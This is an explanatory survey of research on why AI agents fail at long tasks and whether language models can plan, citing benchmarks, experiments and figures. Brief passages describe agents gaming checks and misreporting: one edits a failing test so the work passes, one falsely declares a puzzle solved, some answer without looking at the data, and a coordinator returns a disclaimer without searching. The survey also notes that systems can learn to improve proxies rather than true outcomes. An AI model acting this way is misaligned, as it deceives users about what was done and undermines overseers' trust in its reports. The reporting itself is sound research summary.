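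Rewarding only the outcome can sometimes teach a model to find errors in individual steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to judge completed attempts and rewarded only the final verdict. On agent tasks, the models also became 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points better at finding the first wrong step. The gains were larger in mathematics, where judging an answer usually means checking each line. An agent may fail because it left something out, in which case there may be no clearly wrong step to find.

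### Two experiments with longer tasks

BEACON, a method from Wang and colleagues, uses milestones as a compromise between rewarding every step and rewarding only the final result. A milestone is a verifiable change, such as picking up the right object, and BEACON rewards the actions that lead up to it. It also compares each stretch of an attempt only with other attempts that reached the same milestone. If an agent finds a potato but then makes a mistake with the table, the mistake doesn't count against how it found the potato.

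They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text simulation:

| Training method | Success on short tasks (up to 4 steps) | Success on long tasks (more than 7 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, outcome reward only | 76.7% | 53.5% |
| BEACON | 96.8% | 92.9% |

These lengths count the steps in the best possible solution, so even the "long" tasks are short compared with programming tasks. BEACON also needs an environment that shows when the agent has reached a milestone, which a simulated kitchen does easily but a research project may not.

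Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) worked at a much larger scale in *T1*. They trained a 122-billion-parameter model to complete tasks by typing commands into a computer, with some attempts running to more than 300 turns. One kind of task requires searching hundreds of versions of a program for the source of a bug, then fixing it. The reward was the number of tests passed divided by 20, so partial solutions received some reward. The reward still arrived only at the end of the attempt, and a critic estimated how much credit each earlier part deserved.

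Training raised the model's success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 49.4% to 64.0%, a gain of 13 tasks out of 89. Most of the gain came from tasks of medium difficulty, where success rose from 58% to 78%. On hard tasks, it rose only from 30% to 33%. On a separate benchmark of longer tasks, which gives partial credit, the average score rose from 23.6 to 27.9.

An earlier run with a pass-or-fail reward reached 47.2%, but it started from a weaker model and used different tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of partial credit. When Yang and colleagues replaced the critic with GRPO, the score was 51.7% at both checkpoints they tested.

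The trained model also worked longer, averaging 94 turns per task in one evaluation, compared with 32 before this training. Some of the extra work was wasted. On six tasks it failed, it used between 164 and 473 turns before running out of time.

### The cost of long episodes

With 1,000 hours of computing time, a developer can run 60,000 one-minute attempts or 125 eight-hour attempts. If each attempt ends in one pass or fail, the short tasks provide 480 times as many results. Each batch in Yang and colleagues' main run used hundreds of hours of computing time, and one round of training took about an hour even with many attempts running at once.

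To avoid waiting for the slowest, they started about 560 attempts, kept the first 512 to finish and cancelled the rest. The cancelled attempts came disproportionately from the hardest kinds of task, so the model had fewer chances to learn from them.

Starting with short attempts can make training less wasteful. *Long-MDR* (2026) trained research agents on attempts with more than 75 rounds of tool use. It found that the agents made poor use of such long attempts early in training, so it increased the length gradually as they improved.

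Faster computers can't remove every delay. A test suite can check within minutes whether a program works, but finding out whether other programmers can maintain it may take a year. A doctor may wait even longer to learn whether a treatment prevented a relapse. Developers can train a system on quicker substitutes, such as expert ratings or early blood tests, but the system may learn to improve the substitute rather than the result they care about.

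### Do models do better on short tasks because they practised them more?

*5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks*, an essay drawing on its author's experience at the research organisation METR, suggests that models do worse on long tasks because they have probably trained on more short ones. Short tasks are easier to create, and a fixed computing budget covers more of them.

Yang and colleagues' experience supports the premise, since their project set out to train on long tasks but still discarded some of the slowest attempts. The agent's attempts averaged only about 10 turns at the start of training and 21 by the end, although some ran far longer. The small gain on hard tasks also fits the hypothesis, but those tasks may have been harder for other reasons.

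Other evidence suggests that performance on long tasks depends on what a model learns from each attempt as well as how many long tasks it attempts. BEACON and GRPO used the same training configuration, yet BEACON cut the gap between short and long tasks from 23 percentage points to 4. Practice can also transfer between kinds of task. Debugging made up only 1.3% of Yang and colleagues' training tasks, but their model solved all five debugging tasks on Terminal-Bench, a small sample.

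Long tasks also differ from short ones in ways that have nothing to do with training. According to the METR essay, they tend to be less well defined and require more judgement, and some need specialised knowledge. A model might therefore do worse on them even if it had been trained equally on both. A fairer test would be to give two copies of a model the same computing budget, train one on short tasks and the other on long tasks from the same field, and compare them on new tasks of every length.

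## Can language models plan?

A language model writes a plan one token at a time, and each token takes one pass through its network. The model can do some of the planning within a single pass. It can also plan in writing, by working through the problem before it answers, and the two methods have very different limits.

### What one pass can compute

Most language models are *transformers*, networks that process all their input tokens at once through a fixed number of layers. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that a single pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. A problem is in TC⁰ if circuits of simple gates can solve it without any signal passing through more than a fixed number of gates in a row, however long the input. The circuit may need to be wider for longer inputs.

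Keeping track of shuffled cups seems to need more depth than that. Suppose the task is to give the final order of five cups in a row after n instructions such as "move the first cup to the end". Following the instructions one by one takes n steps. A faster method combines each pair of neighbouring instructions into one, then repeats this on the results, so 128 instructions take seven rounds. But the number of rounds still grows with the list, while a transformer's number of layers is fixed. Most researchers doubt that TC⁰ equals NC¹, a class that contains it. If they are right, no single transformer can solve the task in one pass for lists of every length.

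The theorem also means that no transformer can solve every STRIPS planning problem in one pass. Merrill and Sabharwal caution that this applies only to large enough inputs, so a transformer might easily solve small planning problems. They think the limit comes from the same parallel design that makes transformers fast to train, and that any equally parallel network would probably share it.

### What written steps add

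A model that can write before answering could note the order of the cups after each instruction. Each pass would then need only the latest order and the next instruction, which turns one impossible pass into n easy ones. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much such notes, known as a *chain of thought*, can add:

| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
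|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most slightly more |
| About n | Any process with a fixed number of states, such as the cups |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P, which a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The last two rows assume a slightly idealised transformer and show only that suitable network weights exist, not that training will find them. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) gives a related result that T written steps are enough to solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve.

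Writing out intermediate steps doesn't remove the worst-case limit from section 4. If STRIPS planning is outside P, as researchers generally assume, some planning problems need more than polynomially many written steps.

In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested the theory on a mathematical version of the cup problem with 60 possible rearrangements of five objects. They trained small transformers, most with four layers, on lists of 8 to 128 instructions. Models that wrote down each intermediate result solved lists of every length. When the researchers erased those notes before the final answer, accuracy fell to chance, about 1 in 60. Models trained without notes succeeded only on short lists, and adding layers let them handle somewhat longer ones.

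Larger reasoning models also depend on what they write. On two sets of mathematics problems, erasing the chain of thought lowered open-weight models' accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling its individual tokens was as harmful as erasing it, but shuffling its sentences did not lower accuracy. These experiments don't prove that the problems require written steps, because nobody knows the best score a model could reach on them in a single pass. A model that has learned to rely on written steps may also do worse without them than one trained to answer directly.

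### Why next-token training can miss the first move

A network may be able to represent a good planner and still not learn to be one. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, demonstrated this with a simple path-finding task. The model receives a shuffled list of links between numbered points, a start and a goal:

5→8, 4→7, 2→6, 4→9, 7→2, 9→5; start 4, goal 8.

Two paths lead from the start, 4→9→5→8 and 4→7→2→6, and the model has to write out the one that reaches the goal, 8. Only the first move is hard to choose, because nothing about 9 or 7 indicates which one leads to 8. Working backwards from 8 to 5 to 9 shows that the first move should be to 9.

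Ordinary training hides this because the model sees the correct earlier tokens while it learns to predict each new one, a procedure called *teacher forcing*. Once it has the 9, it can predict the 5 by looking up the link that starts at 9. The model quickly learns this shortcut, which Bachmann and Nagarajan call the "Clever Hans cheat" after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer. After that, only predicting the first move can still teach the model to look ahead, and a nearly correct backward search predicts that move no better than a guess. If the search takes five operations and the network has ten candidates for each, only one combination in 100,000 reliably gives the right answer.

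The models fitted up to 200,000 training graphs perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape with d paths, they found the right path about 1/d of the time, the same as guessing. When the researchers supplied a random first move, the models nearly always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. Both transformers and Mamba, a different kind of network, failed this way, so the transformer design can't be the whole cause.

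This problem differs from LeCun's build-up of small errors (section 3) because here the model gets the first token that matters wrong at least half the time. A program could still find the path by making the model try each option for that token in turn, but the model would contribute nothing to the choice.

Bachmann and Nagarajan proposed two remedies. The first has the model write the path backwards, from goal to start, which removes the need for the shortcut because every step becomes a simple lookup. Even small models then learned the task. The second removes the shortcut by hiding the correct earlier tokens during training. This worked on some of the easier graphs, but on most graphs the model couldn't even fit the training examples.

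A more practical remedy is *multi-token prediction*, which trains the network on the same text to predict more than one token at a time. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested it on graphs with two paths in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*. After 500,000 examples, a model trained to predict two tokens at a time found the right path every time, while ordinary training never got beyond 50%. On logic puzzles in which the model must make each variable true or false so that every condition holds, accuracy rose from 10.4% with ordinary training to 87.5% when the model predicted seven tokens at a time. On Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%.

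Developers already use multi-token prediction in large models such as DeepSeek-V3, though *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) describes that model's lookahead window, set to three, as small. The survey *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) notes that such models often look only four or five tokens ahead and lack a mechanism for planning a whole text.

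Later experiments also found some lookahead without any change to the training method. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, asked models for only the first move on similar graphs, with no written reasoning. They counted a model as able to plan at a given depth if it did detectably better than guessing:

| Model | Greatest depth at which it beat guessing |
|---|---|
| Small transformer trained from scratch | 3 steps |
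| GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, after training on the task | 5 steps |
| GPT-5.4, given examples in its prompt | 7 steps |
| A model trained to write out the backward search | 20 steps, the most they tried |

In the first three rows of the table, the models could not write out steps. Models that had learned five-step problems could also solve some eight-step ones, but training directly on six-, seven- or eight-step problems taught them nothing. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which small transformers learned at least 15 steps in a single pass when training also included easier problems. The low numbers therefore come more from the difficulty of discovering the method from right and wrong answers alone than from a limit on what the network could carry out.

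### PlanBench and the disguised blocks

Early tests of whole language models strongly supported the sceptics. In 2023, Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues released PlanBench, a set of planning problems that includes Blocksworld, the block-stacking domain from section 4. In another version, Mystery Blocksworld, they gave the actions and facts misleading names, so that picking up a block might become "attack", but kept the solutions the same. The names don't affect a classical planner, but a model that relies on familiar descriptions of stacking blocks should do worse.

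GPT-4 solved about a third of the ordinary problems and almost none of the disguised ones. Prompting did not help much. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) summarises studies by Stechly and colleagues, in which language models were poor at correcting their own plans and gained little from writing out their reasoning.

The first reasoning models did far better. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), Valmeekam and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary Blocksworld problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones, known as Mystery Blocksworld. The Mystery Blocksworld result showed that language models could do more than recall familiar text when planning, but the much lower score meant that their performance still depended heavily on the names used in the problems.

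These problems were also small. PlanBench's Blocksworld has at most five blocks, and no problem needs more than 16 steps. Researchers still use the benchmark, but a high score on it is now only weak evidence that a model can plan.

### Language models against classical planners

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) ran a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* and later updated it with models from 2026. They generated 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The largest Blocksworld problem had 477 blocks, and some plans ran to more than 1,000 steps. Each language model had one attempt at each problem, without tools, and a separate program checked the plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes per problem. A valid plan of any length counted as a solution.

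| System | Solved with normal names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (classical planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

DecStar and Scorpion Maidu each won a track of the 2023 competition, so they were strong opponents. Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 problems over Scorpion Maidu is small, though, and depends on the choice of domains. The model beat Scorpion Maidu in four domains and lost in the other four. Its biggest advantage was in Childsnack, which involves making sandwiches and serving them to children with allergies, where it solved 44 problems to the planner's 23. Without that domain, the planner would have led by 10.

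The models did best in domains where the same short sequence of actions repeats many times. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often used the method from section 4 of putting every block on the table first, which needs hardly any search. In Sokoban, where a careless push can leave a box permanently stuck, it solved 15 problems and Scorpion Maidu solved 22. In Rovers, which requires coordinating several planetary vehicles, it solved 16 to the planner's 31. A long valid plan therefore shows that a model can keep track of a changing state for hundreds of steps, but not necessarily that it compared many alternatives.

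After every name was replaced with a random string, DeepSeek-R1 solved 41% fewer problems, GPT-5 26% fewer and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 6% fewer. Gemini's written reasoning showed that it recognised four of the eight disguised domains from their structure, for example by noticing that the rules described pushing boxes around a grid. Recognition doesn't seem to explain its score, though, because it solved seven fewer problems across those four domains and seven fewer across the four it never recognised.

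A newer experiment found a larger effect on much easier problems. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gave a language model Blocksworld problems that take at most 12 steps and gradually renamed the facts used to describe them. Its success rate fell from 67.5% with no renaming to 40% with every name changed. The model wrote more malformed actions and more actions whose preconditions did not hold, but it never refused to answer. The paper's introduction cites a finding that leading models solve fewer than 3% of standard planning benchmarks, but Corrêa and colleagues' results contradict this for the strongest recent models.

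Classical planners still need far less hardware than language models. They often solve a problem within seconds on a single processor core, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 gibibytes of graphics memory. They are also clearly better at finding the shortest plan, rather than just any plan that works.

### Should something else check the plan?

In the 2024 paper *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati and his colleagues argued that language models should propose plans and other programs should verify them. In their design, the model suggests a plan, a checker looks for errors, and the model uses the checker's report to try again until a plan passes.

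The design works because checking a plan is much easier than finding one. To check a STRIPS plan, a program goes through its actions in order, confirming that each one's preconditions hold and then updating the facts. If a plan for the three blocks in section 4 begins by moving A onto B, the checker rejects it immediately because C is still on top of A. Checking time grows only in proportion to the plan's length, and the checker never accepts an invalid plan.

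Repeated proposals can also make up for an unreliable model. If each attempt had an independent 40% chance of being valid, there would be a 92% chance that at least one of five was valid. But real attempts are unlikely to be independent, since a model may well repeat a mistake on the same problem. The loop also isn't guaranteed to find a plan, even when one exists.

The "can't plan" half of Kambhampati's position no longer holds for reasoning models. Gemini 3.1 Pro found valid plans for 245 of 360 problems without feedback from a checker. But it failed on the other 115, and Corrêa and colleagues needed a checker to find out which plans worked. There is still good reason to verify a plan when a bad one would cause harm.

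Another approach is to have the model write a program that does the planning. In *GenePlan* (2026), a language model writes and repeatedly improves a program for each domain, and the program then produces plans for new problems. The programs scored 0.91 on average, where 1 means that every plan was as good as the best one known. Fast Downward, a leading classical planner, scored 0.93 with a 30-minute limit, and a language model that reasoned in writing scored 0.64. Meaningful names mattered here too, since removing them severely reduced the model's ability to write working programs.

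A model can also write just one part of a planner. In *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2026), language models wrote the rules that estimate how far a state is from the goal, and an ordinary search program used them. The combination matched or beat an established hierarchical planner in six of seven domains.

Coding agents extend this idea, because they can write a search program, run it and correct it when it fails. This largely fits Kambhampati's division of labour, since an ordinary program still carries out the search and running the code provides an outside check. But the model now contributes the search method as well as a guess at the answer, which is a larger role than his title suggests.

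His proposal is hardest to apply where nobody can write a complete checker. A STRIPS checker is given the exact effects of every action, but no program can confirm in advance that a treatment plan will cure the woman in section 1. Even a plan that is valid according to a description of the world can still fail if the description is wrong.

### Signs of planning inside the network

Written reasoning makes some planning visible, but researchers have also looked for plans that a model never writes down. The best-known example is in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its internal activity already represented "rabbit", the word it then used as the rhyme.

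The researchers then changed that activity to see whether the writing would change. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a line that led naturally to that word. The model had therefore chosen an ending before it reached the end of the line, and that choice helped shape the words leading up to it.

This is real lookahead, but over a very short distance. The model chose one word and wrote a single line leading to it. It didn't have to predict how anything outside the text would respond, and the experiment gives no evidence that it compared long sequences of choices.

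The path-finding experiments show in more detail how lookahead can work, though mostly in tiny networks. When Xu and colleagues' small transformer solved a graph, its attention was concentrated on the links between the goal and the start and moved backwards along them from layer to layer. When it failed, its attention was spread almost evenly over all the paths. Huang and colleagues found a similar backward process in a two-layer network trained with multi-token prediction. The first layer picked out the goal, and the second found the point just before it.

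In Xu and colleagues' study, the larger models usually found the right path on graphs deeper than those they had trained on, but they traced it back only partway and named a later point on the path instead of the first move. This is what one would expect if each backward step uses up some of the network's limited number of layers.

Seven hidden steps on a simple graph are far fewer than the hundreds in the longest plans that Corrêa and colleagues collected. The models that produced those plans reasoned at length first, and Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens. Xu and colleagues see a safety benefit here, because if models have to write down any complicated plan, people can read it before the model acts. That would stop being true if better training taught models to plan more deeply in a single pass.

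## Why do systems fail at long tasks when they can do every step?

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), a paper from Apple, reported that reasoning models could solve small versions of several puzzles but failed completely at larger versions with the same rules. It concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to solve problems. Critics replied that the models understood the puzzles, and had either run out of room to write the answer or made a mistake while carrying out a correct plan.

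### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best known of the four puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi from section 4. The player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 31 moves with five discs, 255 with eight and 1,023 with ten. The models had to write out every move.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using written reasoning, almost always solved the puzzle with five discs but rarely with eight or more. Ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models on the easiest puzzles and worse on the medium ones, and both kinds scored zero on the hardest.

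Two other findings suggested a limit on reasoning itself. As the puzzles approached the size at which a model failed, it began to write less reasoning, although it usually had plenty of its 64,000-token allowance left. The models also failed at about the same size when they were given the algorithm and only had to follow it.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the language model Claude Opus, blamed the tests. At about ten tokens per move, the answer for 13 discs takes some 82,000 tokens, more than the models were allowed. Models also cut long answers short on purpose, and one wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs, several models nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran too few trials for a precise figure. He also noticed that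 some versions of another puzzle, River Crossing, had no solution. Pairs of people must cross a river under rules about who may be left together, and six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three.

The criticism of River Crossing is correct, and *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes it too. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already failed with three pairs, who can cross in 11 moves. The token limit doesn't explain the failures on the Tower of Hanoi with eight discs, since the solution needs only about 2,550 tokens. Writing a program to solve the Tower of Hanoi is also a different task, because it is a standard programming exercise and a computer then makes the moves.

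Sinha and colleagues drew a narrower conclusion from the Apple results, that the models had the right plan but made mistakes in executing it. Their evidence was that the models followed the plan for many moves before going wrong. By the pⁿ formula from section 3, a model that gets 99.5% of its moves right will still fail the eight-disc puzzle almost three times in four.

A constant error rate doesn't explain everything, however. With ten discs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves before its first error, but with 12 it made an error before move 50. The shortest solution for 12 discs begins with all 1,023 moves of the shortest solution for ten, so the early moves were no harder. Unless the difference is due to chance (there were only 25 attempts at each size), the model must have worked differently on the larger puzzle.

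The test also required the models to keep track of every disc without seeing a board. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) points out that this can make poor tracking look like poor reasoning, so it has models use a tool to make one move at a time.

### A task with nothing to plan

To study execution alone, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that supplies both the plan and the knowledge it requires. The model receives a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, it receives a word, looks up the number, adds it to a running total and reports the result. If "apple" is 40 and "chair" is −15, the correct total is 40 after "apple" and 25 after "chair".

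In the first experiment, seven open-weight models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families had to answer without writing any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69, so the models' accuracy must have fallen over successive turns. Larger models lasted longer, although the task required no extra knowledge and the smaller ones could do a single step.

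Sinha and colleagues then measured how many words a model could add up in a single reply and still be right at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 managed no more than six. Reasoning models did far better:

| Model | Words added in one reply | Accuracy per word implied by the pⁿ formula |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.990% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.948% |
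| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.942% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.814% |

GPT-5 completed a task 18 times as long as the one Gemini 2.5 Pro completed, but their implied accuracies per word differ by less than 0.2 percentage points. These models date from 2025, so the lengths are a poor guide to current models' limits.

A network could in theory add many numbers in a list in parallel, so Sinha and colleagues repeated the test with a chain of 2 × 2 matrix multiplications, which are harder to do in parallel. None of the models could multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, but they could handle much longer chains with it.

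### When a model reads its own mistakes

Accuracy in the first experiment could have fallen for two reasons. The models might have struggled with the growing amount of text, or the mistakes already in that text might have led to new ones. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's answers from earlier turns with a chosen mixture of right and wrong totals. They then measured the model's step accuracy on turn 100, ignoring any error carried over from earlier totals.

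Both causes mattered. Even when every earlier answer was correct, the smaller models did worse on turn 100 than on turn 1. Their accuracy fell further as the record contained more wrong answers, an effect Sinha and colleagues call *self-conditioning*. A likely reason is that language models learn to continue text in the way it has gone so far, so a record full of wrong sums makes another wrong sum more likely.

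Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect on turn 100 when the record of earlier answers was correct, but they still did worse when it contained errors. Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning, however, were just as accurate on turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when the record was correct.

Sinha and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The first is that reinforcement learning rewards a model for getting the task right, not for continuing the text plausibly. The second is that the software deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models may have approached each turn afresh. Ordinary models also lasted longer when the researchers deleted all but the latest turns, which supports the second explanation. Deleting old turns works for a running total because the last total contains everything the model needs. It would be unsafe in a task like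 treating a patient, where the first week's notes may mention an allergy.

Self-conditioning also seems to affect agents on more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues examined logs of failed attempts and found signs of agents repeating or building on their own errors in about 48% of failures on ALFWorld (household tasks), 33% on WebShop (a simulated shop) and 20% on GAIA (questions for general assistants). They caution that deciding which steps were wrong is subjective in these tasks, which is why they relied on the simpler experiment.

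### Lost details, drifting goals and false finishes

A running total is a single number, but an agent repairing a large program has to remember its instructions, its earlier decisions and what it has already tried. When this record grows too long for the model to read, the harness has to shorten it. If each summary is made from the one before and has a 95% chance of keeping a particular detail, that detail has about a 60% chance of surviving ten summaries. Training may not teach models to deal with this. One reader of *5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks* suggested in a comment that training gives a model no incentive to take notes if every training attempt fits within its context.

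An agent can also remember everything and still drift from its goal. For example, a user might ask it to make a program faster without changing the results. The agent makes a change that causes a test to fail, spends 50 turns on that test, and finally edits the test so that the program passes. Each decision follows from the one before, but the result is no longer what the user asked for. Chen and colleagues list this drift among the typical failures of long tasks, along with losing track of earlier decisions and declaring half-finished work done.

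*BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example of false completion. A small Qwen3 model attempted the seven-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes at least 127 moves. At move 23 it put a disc on top of a smaller one. It continued making invalid moves until move 63, when it generated the false statement that all the discs had reached the last peg.

Stronger models can also finish too soon. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) counted how often data-analysis agents answered a question without using a tool to look at the data. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 did this in 24% of the tasks on one benchmark and 32% on another. High reasoning effort reduced both figures to 3%. The newer GPT-5.5 still did so at every level of effort, and at low effort it answered 96% and 98% of the tasks without looking at the data. Its behaviour changed only when the harness required evidence from outside the model.

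More reasoning can even cause this failure. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026), a coordinating model reasoned that an online document was probably inaccessible and returned a disclaimer without searching.

Telling a model to check its work often fails when the model has only its own output to go on. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that self-correction of this kind doesn't reliably improve reasoning. When Sinha and colleagues asked models to recheck the running total on every turn, the Gemma3 models improved at first, but the extra writing filled their context sooner and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved, partly because they made new arithmetic errors while checking. A failed software test is more useful because it gives the model information it didn't already have.

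Many of these problems depend on the harness as well as the model. The harness determines what stays in the record, when the original instructions are repeated, and whether a task counts as finished when the agent says it is. According to Chen and colleagues, the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness, and nobody has worked out how much of an agent's ability comes from the model and how much from the harness.

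### Five possible explanations

The METR essay on long tasks sets aside how models were trained and asks which features of long tasks make them hard for the models that exist. It proposes five answers:

| Proposed cause | Evidence for it | Reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Long tasks are less well defined and need more judgement | Complaints about careless or tasteless AI work | No controlled test; programs can still score METR's long tasks |
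| Long tasks need specialised knowledge | Many of METR's long tasks involve cryptography or machine learning | Models seem to know a lot about these fields |
| More steps give more chances for a random error | Small differences in step accuracy can explain large differences in length | An agent's failure rate falls as a task goes on; time horizons differ between fields |
| The agent ends up in unfamiliar situations or repeats its own errors | The running-sum experiments with altered records | Reasoning removed self-conditioning in the Qwen3 models |
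| The agent manages time and resources badly | Agents misjudge how long their work takes and persist with failing approaches | Mostly observation so far |

Random errors and self-conditioning have the best experimental support, although the experiments used much simpler tasks than METR's. The evidence on time management is less formal, but it fits Yang and colleagues' observation (section 5) that an agent spent hundreds of turns on tasks it never solved.

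Random errors can play a large part even though the falling failure rate doesn't fit the simplest version of that theory, which predicts a level rate. The falling rate also seems to contradict the other better-supported explanation, that errors lead to more errors, which predicts a rising rate. But the average can fall even if some attempts never become more reliable. Suppose half of all attempts have a 5% chance of failing at each step and the other half have a 0.1% chance. The average failure rate on the first step is about 2.6%. After 50 steps, most of the weaker attempts have failed, so the rate among the remaining attempts is only about 0.5%.

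### A million moves without an error

If models fail because errors build up in one long attempt, splitting the task into separate steps might prevent the failures. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tried this on the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, uses a separate call to a language model for each move. Each call receives the general strategy, the current position and the previous move. It returns one new move and the resulting position, which the system passes to the next call. No call sees the long record of earlier moves, so mistakes in that record cannot make the model more likely to err again.

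MAKER corrects errors by voting. It makes several calls for the same move and accepts an answer once it is k votes ahead of every other answer. Suppose each call is right with probability p and, in the worst case, all the wrong calls give the same answer. The right answer then wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

Swapping the right and wrong votes in any sequence where the wrong answer wins gives a sequence where the right answer wins, and this new sequence is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely. Raising the probability that the right answer wins to the power of s gives the chance of completing s moves without an error.

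Each move takes about k/(2p − 1) votes on average. For a 95% chance of solving the whole puzzle, this gives:

| Accuracy of one call | Lead needed | Votes per move | Total votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 3 | 3.2 million |
| 99% | 4 | 4 | 4.3 million |
| 90% | 8 | 10 | 10.5 million |
| 60% | 42 | 210 | 220 million |

Without voting, a model that gets 99.9% of moves right would have practically no chance of making a million correct moves in a row. Requiring each chosen move to lead by three votes is enough to make success likely. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the task's length, so at this accuracy a task 1,000 times longer would need a lead of four.

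The calculation also shows why the steps must be small. A model that is 99% accurate per move would almost never get 1,000 moves in a row right (section 3), so if each call covered 1,000 moves, MAKER would need an enormous number of calls before two complete answers agreed. In general, the computation needed grows exponentially with the number of moves in each call.

Voting helps only if different calls make different mistakes. Meyerson and colleagues ran their chosen model, GPT-4.1 mini, twice on the same 10,000 randomly selected moves and found none that it got wrong both times. They also discarded any reply longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, since either could mean the model's reasoning had gone wrong. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

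MAKER solved the puzzle without an error when it required a lead of three votes for each move. Most moves needed only the minimum three votes, but one took 18 rounds, so a few positions were much harder for the model than others. GPT-4.1 mini, which doesn't write long reasoning before it answers, was cheaper for this job than the proprietary reasoning models. Some of those models cost so much per call that they would have been more expensive even if they made no mistakes and needed no voting.

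Sinha and colleagues found that voting made little difference to the running total, probably because all their votes came from a model reading the same record with no room to reason, so the votes could share the same mistakes. Each MAKER call, by contrast, started from a position that earlier votes had already checked.

The experiment shows that a system can complete a long task reliably even when its individual steps are unreliable, but the Tower of Hanoi suits the method unusually well. The prompt supplied the strategy, a few lines of text described the whole position, and the system could immediately check whether two answers matched. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program could also solve the puzzle. They chose it to measure reliability over a very long task, and leave open how to find the steps.

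### Keeping track through 196 tool calls

MAKER uses a fresh call for each new position. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) instead tested whether a model could carry exact information through one continuous run. They had it calculate MD5, a function that turns a text into a 32-character code called a digest. The calculation updates four large numbers over 64 rounds. A single wrong digit changes the digest completely, so the model can't get the answer by guessing.

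Pai and Xian gave an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, tools that did the arithmetic perfectly. The model had to call the tools in the right order, copy four numbers from one call to the next, and reorder those numbers after each round. A correct run takes 196 tool calls.

With one hosting company, 34 of 105 runs produced a digest, and 21 of those digests (62%) were correct. The other 71 runs produced none because the model looped or stopped early or, in some cases, because the researchers abandoned the run during development. The overall success rate was therefore only 20%. These runs show that a fairly small model can complete such a task, but they are weak evidence that it can do so reliably.

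Most of the failures were bookkeeping errors. The most common new error was putting the four numbers in the wrong order after a round. In seven of the longer runs, the model jumped from round 39 to round 48, which it never did in the successful runs. Voting might not fix an error like this, since several copies of the model could make the same jump.

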